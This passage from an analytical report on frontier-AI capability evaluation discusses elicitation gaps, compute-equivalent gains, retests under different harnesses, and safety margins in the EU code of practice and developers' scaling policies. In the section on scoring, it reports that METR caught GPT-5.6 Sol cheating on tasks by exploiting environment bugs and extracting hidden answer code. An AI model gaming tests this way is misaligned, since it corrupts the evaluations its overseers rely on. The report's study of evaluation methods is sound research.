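Even a well-measured gap in points is hard to carry over to another test. The same improvement might add 15 points on a test where the model scores 40% but only 3 where it scores 95%. METR partly avoided this problem by comparing its gains with the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) developed a unit for this kind of comparison, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*.

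Take a model trained with an amount of computing power C, and measure its score after the improvement. Then estimate the computing power C′ that it would take to train a model that reaches the same score without the improvement. The gain is

CEG = C′/C

A CEG of 5 means the improvement raised the test score as much as using five times the training compute would have. One example is a new way of training a model that checks mathematical solutions, which raised the score by 8 points. On the same test, a model with about 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher. If the score rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, a gain of 8 points corresponds to a CEG of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

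| Improvement | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Agent that searches over many attempts (LATS) | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
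| Second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 times |

The one-time costs show who could afford such gains. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute to train GPT-4, and 0.05% of that is $25,000. This exceeds the $10,000 budget of the individual in RAND's second-lowest tier of attackers but is well within the $1 million budget of the undergraduate in Magic's policy.

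A margin in this unit would be a factor k. If s(C) is the expected score of a model trained with compute C, the developer treats the model as below the threshold only if

s(kC) < T

Suppose ten times as much compute adds 20 points on the hacking test for a model that scores around 40%. A margin of k = 5 is then 20 × log₁₀(5), or 14 points. On a second test, where ten times as much compute adds only 5 points, the same factor gives a margin of 3.5 points. A developer who used a 12-point margin on both tests would have too small a margin on the first and a larger one than necessary on the second.

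The unit also suits a developer who schedules tests by training compute, as Google DeepMind did when it planned a test for every sixfold increase in effective compute. If outsiders can improve a model by the equivalent of 5 times its training compute, a model just short of its next test could perform as if it had 30 times the compute of the last one tested. This assumes the two gains multiply. Davidson and colleagues don't know how improvements combine with scale, and they suspect that several improvements on the same task give less than the product of their separate gains.

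Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers, and in most cases could only show that a smaller improved model beat a larger ordinary one, which gives a lower limit on the CEG. The CEG also depends heavily on the test. Fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a CEG of about 5 on easier tests and about 1,700 on a harder maths test, and adding a vote among many answers raised the maths figure to 1.2 million. They find some of these estimates implausible. A huge CEG may only mean that more training compute barely improves scores on that test, which makes C′ enormous.

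Newer estimates are no more precise. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and found a gain of about ninefold on difficult science questions. Across several pairs of models and three tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value around 10. On about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI looked at, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones.

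The unit may not work for hacking agents. A model without a scaffold can't run commands or browse a network, so no amount of training compute would let it match one that can, and C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing scaffolds with each other instead, but in 2023 they found little data for that. Eli and Joel tried to extend their work into a forecast for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI and also concluded that the data were insufficient. They called for experiments on how improvements combine, and for direct measurements on dangerous-capability tests instead of a general multiplier.

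## Retests of released models under different setups

Some evidence about the elicitation gap comes from comparisons that, unlike those in the previous section, nobody planned. Someone publishes a score for a released model, and later the same people or their critics retest it with different tools, more attempts or another scoring rule. Most of these publications give no error bars, so the comparisons with noise below are often rough calculations.

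### Better tools for the same model

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether language models can find and exploit flaws in small programs. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on buffer overflow tasks, and Meta concluded that language models still needed to improve. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard because the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning or using tools. They reran the original setup, then let the model reason in writing and use tools over several steps.

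| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | Best of 1 attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup, rerun | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Glazunov and Brand describe the improvement as up to twentyfold, from 0.05 to 1.00, but the first score is for one attempt and the second is for ten. In the table, allowing twenty attempts in the original setup added 18 points, while adding reasoning and tools raised the single-attempt score by 69 points. They gave no error bars, but even if the test had only 20 tasks, a 69-point difference would be more than six standard errors.

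These scores include partial credit. In the rerun of the original setup, every success was partial and worth 0.50, so a score of 0.02 means the model earned half credit on about 4% of the tasks and fully solved none. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* cites this retest as evidence that evaluations can't establish an upper bound on capability, but it describes the original result as GPT-4 Turbo exploiting 5% of the vulnerabilities. The retest still supports the argument, because the model probably fully solved an even smaller share.

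The second setup also left some ability unused. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with tools and 20 attempts, but 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added a sentence stating the goal to the prompt.

On a second task type, better tools helped less than a more reliable check for success. With both, GPT-4 Turbo's score for one attempt rose from 0.16 to 0.36. The new check alone raised it to 0.32 in the original setup, which is four fifths of the gain. The researchers then found that some tasks had an unintended easy solution. Removing it lowered the model's best score from 0.76 to 0.55, so the first retest had overstated what the model could do.

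A more recent case comes from HAL, the public leaderboard for AI agents, whose CORE-Bench Hard benchmark tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a score of 42.2% with the CORE-Agent scaffold and 33.3% with HAL's general-purpose one. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Nicholas Carlini contacted the leaderboard's developers within about a week of the model's release with a much better result from a scaffold that used Anthropic's Claude Code, and they spent three days checking it. HAL's page for *Claude Code* gives the new score as 77.8%, at about half the cost. Correcting a few grading errors by hand raised the result further, and the benchmark's page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, now lists it as solved.

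HAL's pages list these scores without error bars, but the percentages fit a test of 45 tasks, with 19 solved at first and 35 later. The first score then has a standard error of 7.4 points and a one-sided upper bound of about 54%. A developer who used the upper-bound rule with a threshold of 60% would have cleared a model that scored 78% a few days later. The older Claude Opus 4.1 also scored 42.2% with Claude Code, so switching scaffolds made as much difference as switching to the newer model.

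METR found no measurable gain on its time-horizon tasks from running the same model in Claude Code instead of METR's own scaffold. Even for a single model, the elicitation gap measured on one test does not reliably predict the gap on another.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

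A harness here is the program that connects the model to the game. It describes the current state of the game, passes on the model's move, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can see. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model carry notes forward between moves, but the model has to decide what to write in them. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and shortens long conversations by "compaction", replacing the older part with a summary.

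ARC Prize measured the two headline scores at different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. Its full results allow a comparison at equal effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
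| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

Reasoning effort changed Astra's score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but hardly at all on the Provider Adapter harness. Most of the large reasoning budget on the Standard harness went to making up for lost memory, so a tester who had only that harness might have wrongly concluded that Astra needed such a budget to play well. The adapter runs also cost less at every level of effort, so higher spending doesn't explain their better scores.

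ARC Prize gives no error bars here. If the hidden set of games were as small as the set of 25 public games, and each game scored between 0% and 100%, the standard error of the 62.7% score would be at most about 10 points, so a difference of 36 points would still be more than three standard errors. The smaller differences are harder to interpret. For example, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning, and it isn't clear whether that was chance.

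OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

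The right score depends on what the tester wants to know. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. But a capability threshold depends on what a user could get from the model. OpenAI uses both memory settings in ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex, and any API customer can turn them on. The Provider Adapter score is therefore closer to c for a threshold decision, and the Standard score would have been at least 36 points too low.

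Mixing scores from the two harnesses also exaggerates progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That is a gain of 92 points, but the gain is only 55 points when both models use the Standard harness.

### Changing how the runs are scored

The tests on GPT-6 Astra changed what the model could do during the test, but a score can also change a great deal after the runs are finished. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks in June and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated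 time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The second and third estimates are both above the upper limit of the first interval, which doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of scoring rule. Under a policy that used the point rule with a 24-hour threshold, Sol would be below the threshold if cheating counted as failure and above it under either of the other treatments.

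All three estimates come from the same setup, so this difference is not an elicitation gap. Counting cheating as success may greatly overstate the model's ability. A model that finds the answer to a 20-hour task in a hidden file hasn't shown that it can do 20 hours of work, and such files are rare in real work. METR's longest tasks are under 30 hours, so an estimate of over 270 hours is far outside the range of its data.

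Counting cheating as failure has the opposite problem, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so it rules out almost nothing.

Elicitation could still have played a part. METR believes the wording of the tasks and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. If clearer instructions led Sol to solve more tasks honestly, that increase would belong in g. METR would need new runs to measure it, because rescoring the old runs can't show what Sol would have done under other instructions.

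METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research tasks and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

The statistical analysis can change a time horizon even when nobody disputes which runs succeeded. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in how METR fitted its success curves, which it corrected on 3 March 2026. The old method penalized steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too flat. For strong models, which solve most of the tasks in the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons were too long. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

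METR also checked other choices, mainly using Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon after the correction was about 12 hours:

- Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the change came from five machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.
- Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved lowered it to 9 hours, although this *improves* the model's results. Rare failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter.
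- Allowing for errors in the human completion times might lower it by 25% to 40%, though METR considers this very uncertain. It estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length.

Lee put the interval for this model at 5 to 66 hours, and all these results are inside it. METR also finds that reasonable analysis choices mostly leave a horizon within its interval, and thinks the selection of tasks adds more uncertainty than the analysis does. The interval for Opus 4.6 was wide enough to cover these choices, even though METR had calculated it to account only for sampling noise. But all three changes lower the estimate, so 12 hours may be too high.

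### Papers that leave out the setup

Readers can tell that two tests used different setups only if the authors report them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked how often academic papers do so. They searched OpenAlex, an index of academic literature, for papers on language models published from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 candidate papers, 18,574 reported a numerical result for a named model on a practical task in medicine, law, programming, education or scientific reasoning. These figures come from the September version of the audit, which first appeared in May 2026.

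A language model read each title and abstract and recorded the models, the settings and how broadly the authors stated their conclusion. It also read the full text of 4,766 papers. To check its work, the two researchers independently coded a sample. Another language model, directed by one of the researchers, settled their disagreements.

Many of the papers tested models with a setting that turns extended reasoning on or off. Only 21.2% of the full texts on such models (111 of 524) reported the setting used, and only 2.2% of the abstracts did. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, changing the reasoning effort moved Astra's score by up to 45 points. In about four in five of these papers, readers can't tell which end of such a range a result comes from.

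Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the evaluation. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, which found the date in 50.9% of them. In the new audit, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the model tested.

The tested models were also often behind the best ones available. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The 10.45-point median is uncertain because the researchers had to assume an evaluation date for most papers, usually 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may also differ from the rest in other ways, so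 the size of the typical gap remains unclear.

Testing an old or cheap model is a different problem from under-eliciting a good one, since even a perfect test of GPT-3.5 would reveal little about GPT-5. The figures on undisclosed settings are more relevant to a capability margin, because a regulator who finds a low score in a paper that omits its settings has no basis for estimating g. The figures don't measure the size of the elicitation gap in any paper, since Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the evaluations and authors may have used a good setup without describing it.

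Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for authors, including the exact model version, evaluation date, reasoning setting and access to tools. It would let later researchers repeat a test and change one setting at a time, which is how Glazunov and Brand separated the effect of tools from that of extra attempts.

### A minimum for the earlier gap

Like the scaffold experiments, a retest gives only a minimum for the gap in the first setup. Let μ₁ be the expected score in the first setup and μ₂ the expected score in the second. If the actor that worries the developer could use the second setup, reachable capability is at least μ₂. The gap in the first test was then

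g₁ = c − μ₁ ≥ μ₂ − μ₁

Opus 4.5's two CORE-Bench scores differed by 36 points. If the test had 45 tasks and the errors in the two scores were independent, the difference has a standard error of 9.6 points and a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 20 points. Even a small test can establish that the first setup left a lot of ability unused.

OpenAI's two settings are available to any customer, but Glazunov and Brand's tools came from a project their team had been working on since mid-2023. A lone attacker with $10,000 might not be able to build tools as good, so the gap for that attacker could be much smaller than 69 points.

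The retest doesn't measure the gap that remains after it, c − μ₂. When Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with tools, nothing in that result indicated that one more sentence in the prompt would raise the score to 0.72. A score near 100% is a partial exception, because it leaves almost no room for improvement on that test. Astra can gain at most a fraction of a point on ARC-AGI-3 because the scale ends there, so its next improvement in elicitation will have to show up on a harder test.

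Published retests are also a poor sample for estimating a typical gap. OpenAI investigated the ARC-AGI-3 harness because its models' scores seemed puzzlingly low, and a company has little reason to look for faults in a setup that makes its model look good. Large changes are also more newsworthy. Suppose researchers retest 20 models, and 17 gain 3 points while three gain 35. The average gain is 7.8 points, but if the researchers publish only the three large gains, readers will see an average of 35.

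Some small results do get published, including the small gain from METR's work on GPT-4 agents and its Claude Code and Codex comparison. METR reported alongside that comparison that earlier checks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also found no major improvement. A developer who set every margin from the CyberSecEval and ARC-AGI-3 cases would probably make many margins too large. But outsiders can't retest a dangerous-capability evaluation whose tasks are secret, so the lack of a published correction to such a score is only weak evidence that its gap was small.

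## What safety policies and the EU code ask a margin to cover

Developers must choose a margin without knowing how large the elicitation gap is. The EU's code of practice lists the errors and changes that this margin must account for. METR has proposed separate allowances for noise and elicitation, while developers' own policies have mostly treated a buffer as room for capabilities to grow between tests.

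### The EU code's safety margin

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. The Commission has confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on margins. Meta is not on the list of signatories.

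A company that doesn't sign the code still has to comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. From then on, the Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. Under the code's own terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find a signatory's margin inadequate.

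The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the margin in Measure 4.1. A company must first define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The company then decides whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas.

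| Area | Examples in Measure 4.1 | In the notation used here |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk | Capability improvements after the assessment | Later growth in c |
| Risk assessments | Under-elicitation; the historical accuracy of similar assessments | g, and by implication ε |
| Safety and security measures | Someone circumvents, disables or subverts them | No equivalent |

Measure 4.1 doesn't mention sampling noise. The margin should still cover it, because noise is an uncertainty in an assessment, but companies have to infer this.

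The last row of the table has little to do with test scores. Suppose a model solves 70% of the hacking tasks, well above the 50% threshold, and its developer relies on a filter that blocks hacking requests. The score can't provide a margin below the threshold, so any margin has to be in the filter, for example by requiring it to block 99.9% of test attacks when 99% seemed enough. The code's safety margin is broader than a capability margin because it applies to the whole decision about whether a risk is acceptable.

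Measure 4.1 gives no unit or minimum size for the margin. A company could state it in percentage points, effective compute or months. It could also use words, since the code allows companies to express risk estimates as labels such as "moderate" or "critical". METR (2025) likewise calls for "appropriate safety margins" in a template for companies that want to base their framework on the code.

The "historical accuracy of similar assessments" suggests a way to calculate a margin. A developer could look up its past evaluations and record how far each score fell short of the best result anyone later got from the same model. If the next shortfall comes from the same distribution as 19 earlier ones, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest of the 20, so a margin equal to the largest past shortfall would be wide enough 95% of the time. With only eight past evaluations, that figure would drop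 to 89%.

Few developers are likely to have 19 comparable evaluations that were later seriously retested. Models and tools also change quickly, so past shortfalls may be a poor guide to future ones. Still, a margin based on eight retests would have some evidence behind it.

### What companies must report

Before a company puts a model on the EU market, it must send the AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated". The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

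Measure 4.1 refers to one safety margin and Measure 7.2 to several, so a company can presumably divide its margin into parts. The developer of the model that solved 38 of 100 tasks could report 8 points for noise and 4 for under-elicitation. It could add that its justification would no longer hold if a new tool raised the scores of similar models by more than 4 points. The AI Office would then know which discovery should lead to a new assessment.

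The report must also explain how the company elicited the model's abilities and scored the results, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples can expose common problems. If the model refused a third of the tasks, five samples have an 87% chance of including at least one refusal. If a software fault ruined 5% of the runs, the chance of including a ruined run is 23%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which would help with rarer faults.

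### Elicitation and statistics in the code

Appendix 3 of the code requires companies to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise under-elicitation, and to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant "misuse actors". Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as work that helps measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". That range is close to reachable capability, c.

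The value of c still depends on which misuse actor the company has in mind. The code has no standard description of people who misuse a model. Companies identify them through their own risk scenarios, so two companies could test similar models against very different levels of effort. The code does describe the non-state groups that might try to steal a model, as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

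The code is more specific about what testers need. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and testers should have enough computing power for reruns, access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and engineers who can fix software bugs and refusals that lower the scores. These requirements don't apply to the lighter tests that companies run between full assessments, so a developer who relies on lighter tests may need to allow for a larger elicitation gap.

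The statistical requirements come under "internal validity", which means that results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting. The glossary's examples of how to demonstrate it include large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power (the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size), and reruns under different conditions.

Companies can choose other ways to show internal validity, and the code doesn't set a confidence level or a decision rule. Measure 4.1 doesn't require them to use the statistical results when they choose a margin. A company could calculate a correct confidence interval to show that its evaluation was rigorous, then pick a margin narrower than the interval.

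Appendix 2 does connect measurement error with a margin, but for a different decision. A company can skip independent external evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that counts as a safe reference. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on each of a set of simple benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The company must also include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to account for uncertainty from "measurement errors".

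Without any tolerance for error, hardly any model would qualify. If two models are equally capable, each has an even chance of scoring higher on any given benchmark. The probability that the new model scores lower on every one of five benchmarks is then (½)⁵, or about 3%.

But the tolerance lets the new model score slightly higher, while the safety margin requires it to score lower. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and both models score 40%. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, the same as for one score. The one-sided upper bound on the new model's advantage is 2.5 points. A cautious company would want the new model to score at least 2.5 points lower, whereas a lenient one might consider 2.5 points negligible and accept a tie or even a slightly higher score. The wording of Appendix 2 seems to allow either approach.

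### METR's separate adjustment

In METR's 2024 protocol, testers deal with noise and elicitation in separate steps. They first rerun the tasks to narrow the confidence interval. They then adjust the score for what further elicitation or training could add, and compare the adjusted score with the threshold.

METR wanted a score in which people could describe a safety buffer, so it didn't use the share of tasks solved. It sorts tasks into seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. Level 0 tasks take a human one to four minutes, and each further level takes four times as long. Testers average the success rates within each level and add up the seven averages to get a total, L. They convert this to a time horizon in hours:

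H = 4^L/60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none at the last two. L is therefore 3.34 and the horizon is 1.7 hours. METR now calculates time horizons from a fitted curve instead, so the two kinds of horizon aren't directly comparable.

The table adds three invented allowances to this example.

| | Allowance | Total L | Horizon |
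|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | | 3.34 | 1.7 hours |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.3 | 3.64 | 2.6 hours |
| Further elicitation | 0.5 | 4.14 | 5.2 hours |
| Training with four times the effective compute | 0.4 | 4.54 | 9.0 hours |

If the threshold is 8 hours, the developer can deploy this model, since its adjusted horizon is 5.2 hours. The developer shouldn't train the larger version without stronger safeguards, because that model could reach 9 hours. The right adjustment therefore depends on the decision. METR notes that a developer who wants to publish a model's weights has to consider how others might fine-tune it, which would increase the elicitation allowance.

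METR didn't recommend sizes for these allowances, but it pointed to its GPT-4 experiment for rough and very uncertain estimates. It also offered a test of whether elicitation had gone far enough. If another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance, the testers should continue elicitation instead of guessing at a large allowance.

Because METR couldn't yet defend a full set of thresholds, it suggested a single, very conservative limit of one hour. METR thought that deploying a model with a horizon below this limit, or training a version with up to four times the effective compute, was unlikely to create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Leading models have almost certainly passed the limit now. METR's newer method put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so a developer can no longer rely on a very low threshold to avoid estimating the allowances.

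METR accepts 95% confidence in the noise step because it expects most of the uncertainty to be about where the threshold should be. According to the protocol's FAQ, a developer can combine a higher threshold with a stricter confidence requirement, or a lower threshold with a looser one.

Suppose a test has a standard error of 5 points. Under the upper-bound rule, a model must score at least 8.2 points below the threshold for 95% confidence and 11.6 points below it for 99%. Raising the required confidence from 95% to 99% therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 3.4 points.

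If the threshold is certainly in the right place, and every value of μ was equally plausible before the test, a model that only just passes has a 5% chance of being above the threshold under the first requirement and a 1% chance under the second. If experts are instead unsure which score is dangerous, and their estimate has a standard deviation of 10 points, the combined standard deviation is √(5² + 10²), or 11.2 points, and the chances rise to 23% and 15%. The stricter requirement then removes only about a third of the risk, instead of four fifths. Halving the experts' uncertainty while keeping the 95% requirement would lower the risk from 23% to 12%.

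### Anthropic's buffers

Anthropic began with a numerical buffer and later dropped it. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the first version, from September 2023, required a sixfold buffer and the use of 1% of compute for elicitation. A model had to be far enough below a threshold that six times as much effective compute wouldn't bring it there. On the hacking test, if ten times as much compute adds 20 points, the buffer would be about 16 points.

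The buffer proved hard to use. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic found several places where it had fallen short of the first policy (Anthropic, 2026). Its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer because its techniques couldn't give confident predictions, so staff relied on observations and rough predictions. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

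A buffer for capability growth starts from the measured score, so if under-elicitation makes that score too low, the gap uses up part of the buffer before the developer does any more training.

Version 2.0, which took effect that month, replaced the sixfold buffer with more general requirements that Anthropic match the effort it expected from potential adversaries and informally estimate how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer".

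Anthropic also allowed six months of improvements after training, rather than three, to accumulate between full assessments. The shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. The longer interval gave testers more time to reduce the elicitation gap, but it also left more time for the model's capabilities to improve before the next assessment.

By May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the required distance only in words. A model had to be "sufficiently far below" the thresholds, and Anthropic had to show that it was unlikely to reach one "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". This margin covers ordinary improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning, including some that nobody has made yet. It therefore combines part of the elicitation gap with later gains, but excludes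 surprising advances from both.

If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The developer has the burden of proof, as under the upper-bound rule, but the policy doesn't specify how unlikely is enough. A new model needed a comprehensive assessment if it represented a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no metric for the effect of those methods.

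The same version had another kind of margin for AI research. Anthropic could rule out its two thresholds for automated research by showing that a model hadn't reached an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that failed at those tasks was presumably far from replacing a researcher. The margin was the difference in difficulty between the checkpoint and the thresholds, and Anthropic didn't have to express it in points.

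Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It has no numerical buffer and doesn't mention statistical noise. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months that present evidence and argue that the remaining risks are justified. These reports could include confidence bounds and an estimate of g, but the policy doesn't require either.

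The policy leaves additional legal requirements to separate documents. Anthropic has signed the EU code, so it has to give the AI Office details of its margins whether or not the public policy contains any.

### Google and OpenAI

Google sets its alert thresholds below the critical levels, and the buffer between them is meant to cover growth in capabilities between tests. Google treats elicitation separately, by requiring conservative evaluations. If those evaluations still understate a model's capabilities, less of the buffer is left to cover growth.

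Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared developers' frameworks in November 2025, when OpenAI was using version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that the framework's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement is difficult to apply, since METR had to judge that the model was below this level without a robust time horizon.

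Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It decided that the model hadn't reached its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's 12-hour estimate suggests that the easier checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour tasks could no longer provide much margin. Anthropic didn't want to rely on the subjective assessments alone, so it also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work.

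### Reviews of how developers justify elicitation

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had reported about elicitation against Appendix 3 of the EU code. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted flexible token limits in the hacking evaluations and results for five attempts per task in some weapons evaluations. Both let the model use more computing power than a single short attempt would.

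A model with a 3% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and a 95% chance in a hundred. Which figure is closer to c depends on the attacker's budget and on how easily the attacker could recognise a success.

The December 2025 framework ratings found that one developer listed its elicitation methods without connecting them to attackers. Such a list shows that the testers made an effort, but to estimate how much of the gap remains, they would also have to say whose effort they were trying to match and whether scores were still rising when they stopped.

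## Why one margin for both gaps can mislead

Suppose a policy sets a single margin of 10 points, so a developer may treat a model as below the 50% threshold only if it solves at most 40% of the tasks. The model that solved 38% passes. The policy doesn't specify how many of the 10 points cover noise and how many cover under-elicitation, and the split depends on how long the test is.

### What noise leaves over

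For one-sided 95% confidence, noise takes 1.645 standard errors. At an observed score of 38%, that is

1.645 × √(0.38 × 0.62/n)

| Tasks (n) | Standard error | Points needed for noise | Points left for under-elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.7 | 12.6 | −2.6 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

With 40 tasks, the margin is too small to cover even the noise. With 100, it leaves 2 points for under-elicitation, a quarter of the 8 points that METR gained with its own work on GPT-4 agents. With 1,000, it leaves almost 8 points. Noise uses up more of the margin when tasks are related. If the 100 tasks are on only 20 networks, as in the earlier example, the standard error is 8.4 points and noise takes up 13.8, which leaves nothing for under-elicitation.

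### A narrow interval around the wrong quantity

If there is an elicitation gap, the developer can make matters worse by replacing the flat margin with the 95% upper confidence bound, U, which adjusts to the length of the test.

Suppose now that the expected score μ is exactly 38% and the elicitation gap g is 8 points, so reachable capability c is 46%. The bound is U = ŝ + 1.645 × SE, and it covers c when

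ŝ + 1.645 × SE ≥ μ + g

Moving μ to the left, moving the noise allowance to the right and dividing by the standard error gives

(ŝ − μ)/SE ≥ g/SE − 1.645

The left side is the sampling noise measured in standard errors, which roughly follows a standard normal distribution. If Φ(x) is the share of that distribution below x, then

coverage of c = Φ(1.645 − g/SE)

With no gap, this is Φ(1.645), or 95%. The table compares U with a bound that simply adds 10 points to the score.

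| Tasks (n) | g/SE | U covers μ | U covers c | Score + 10 points covers c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
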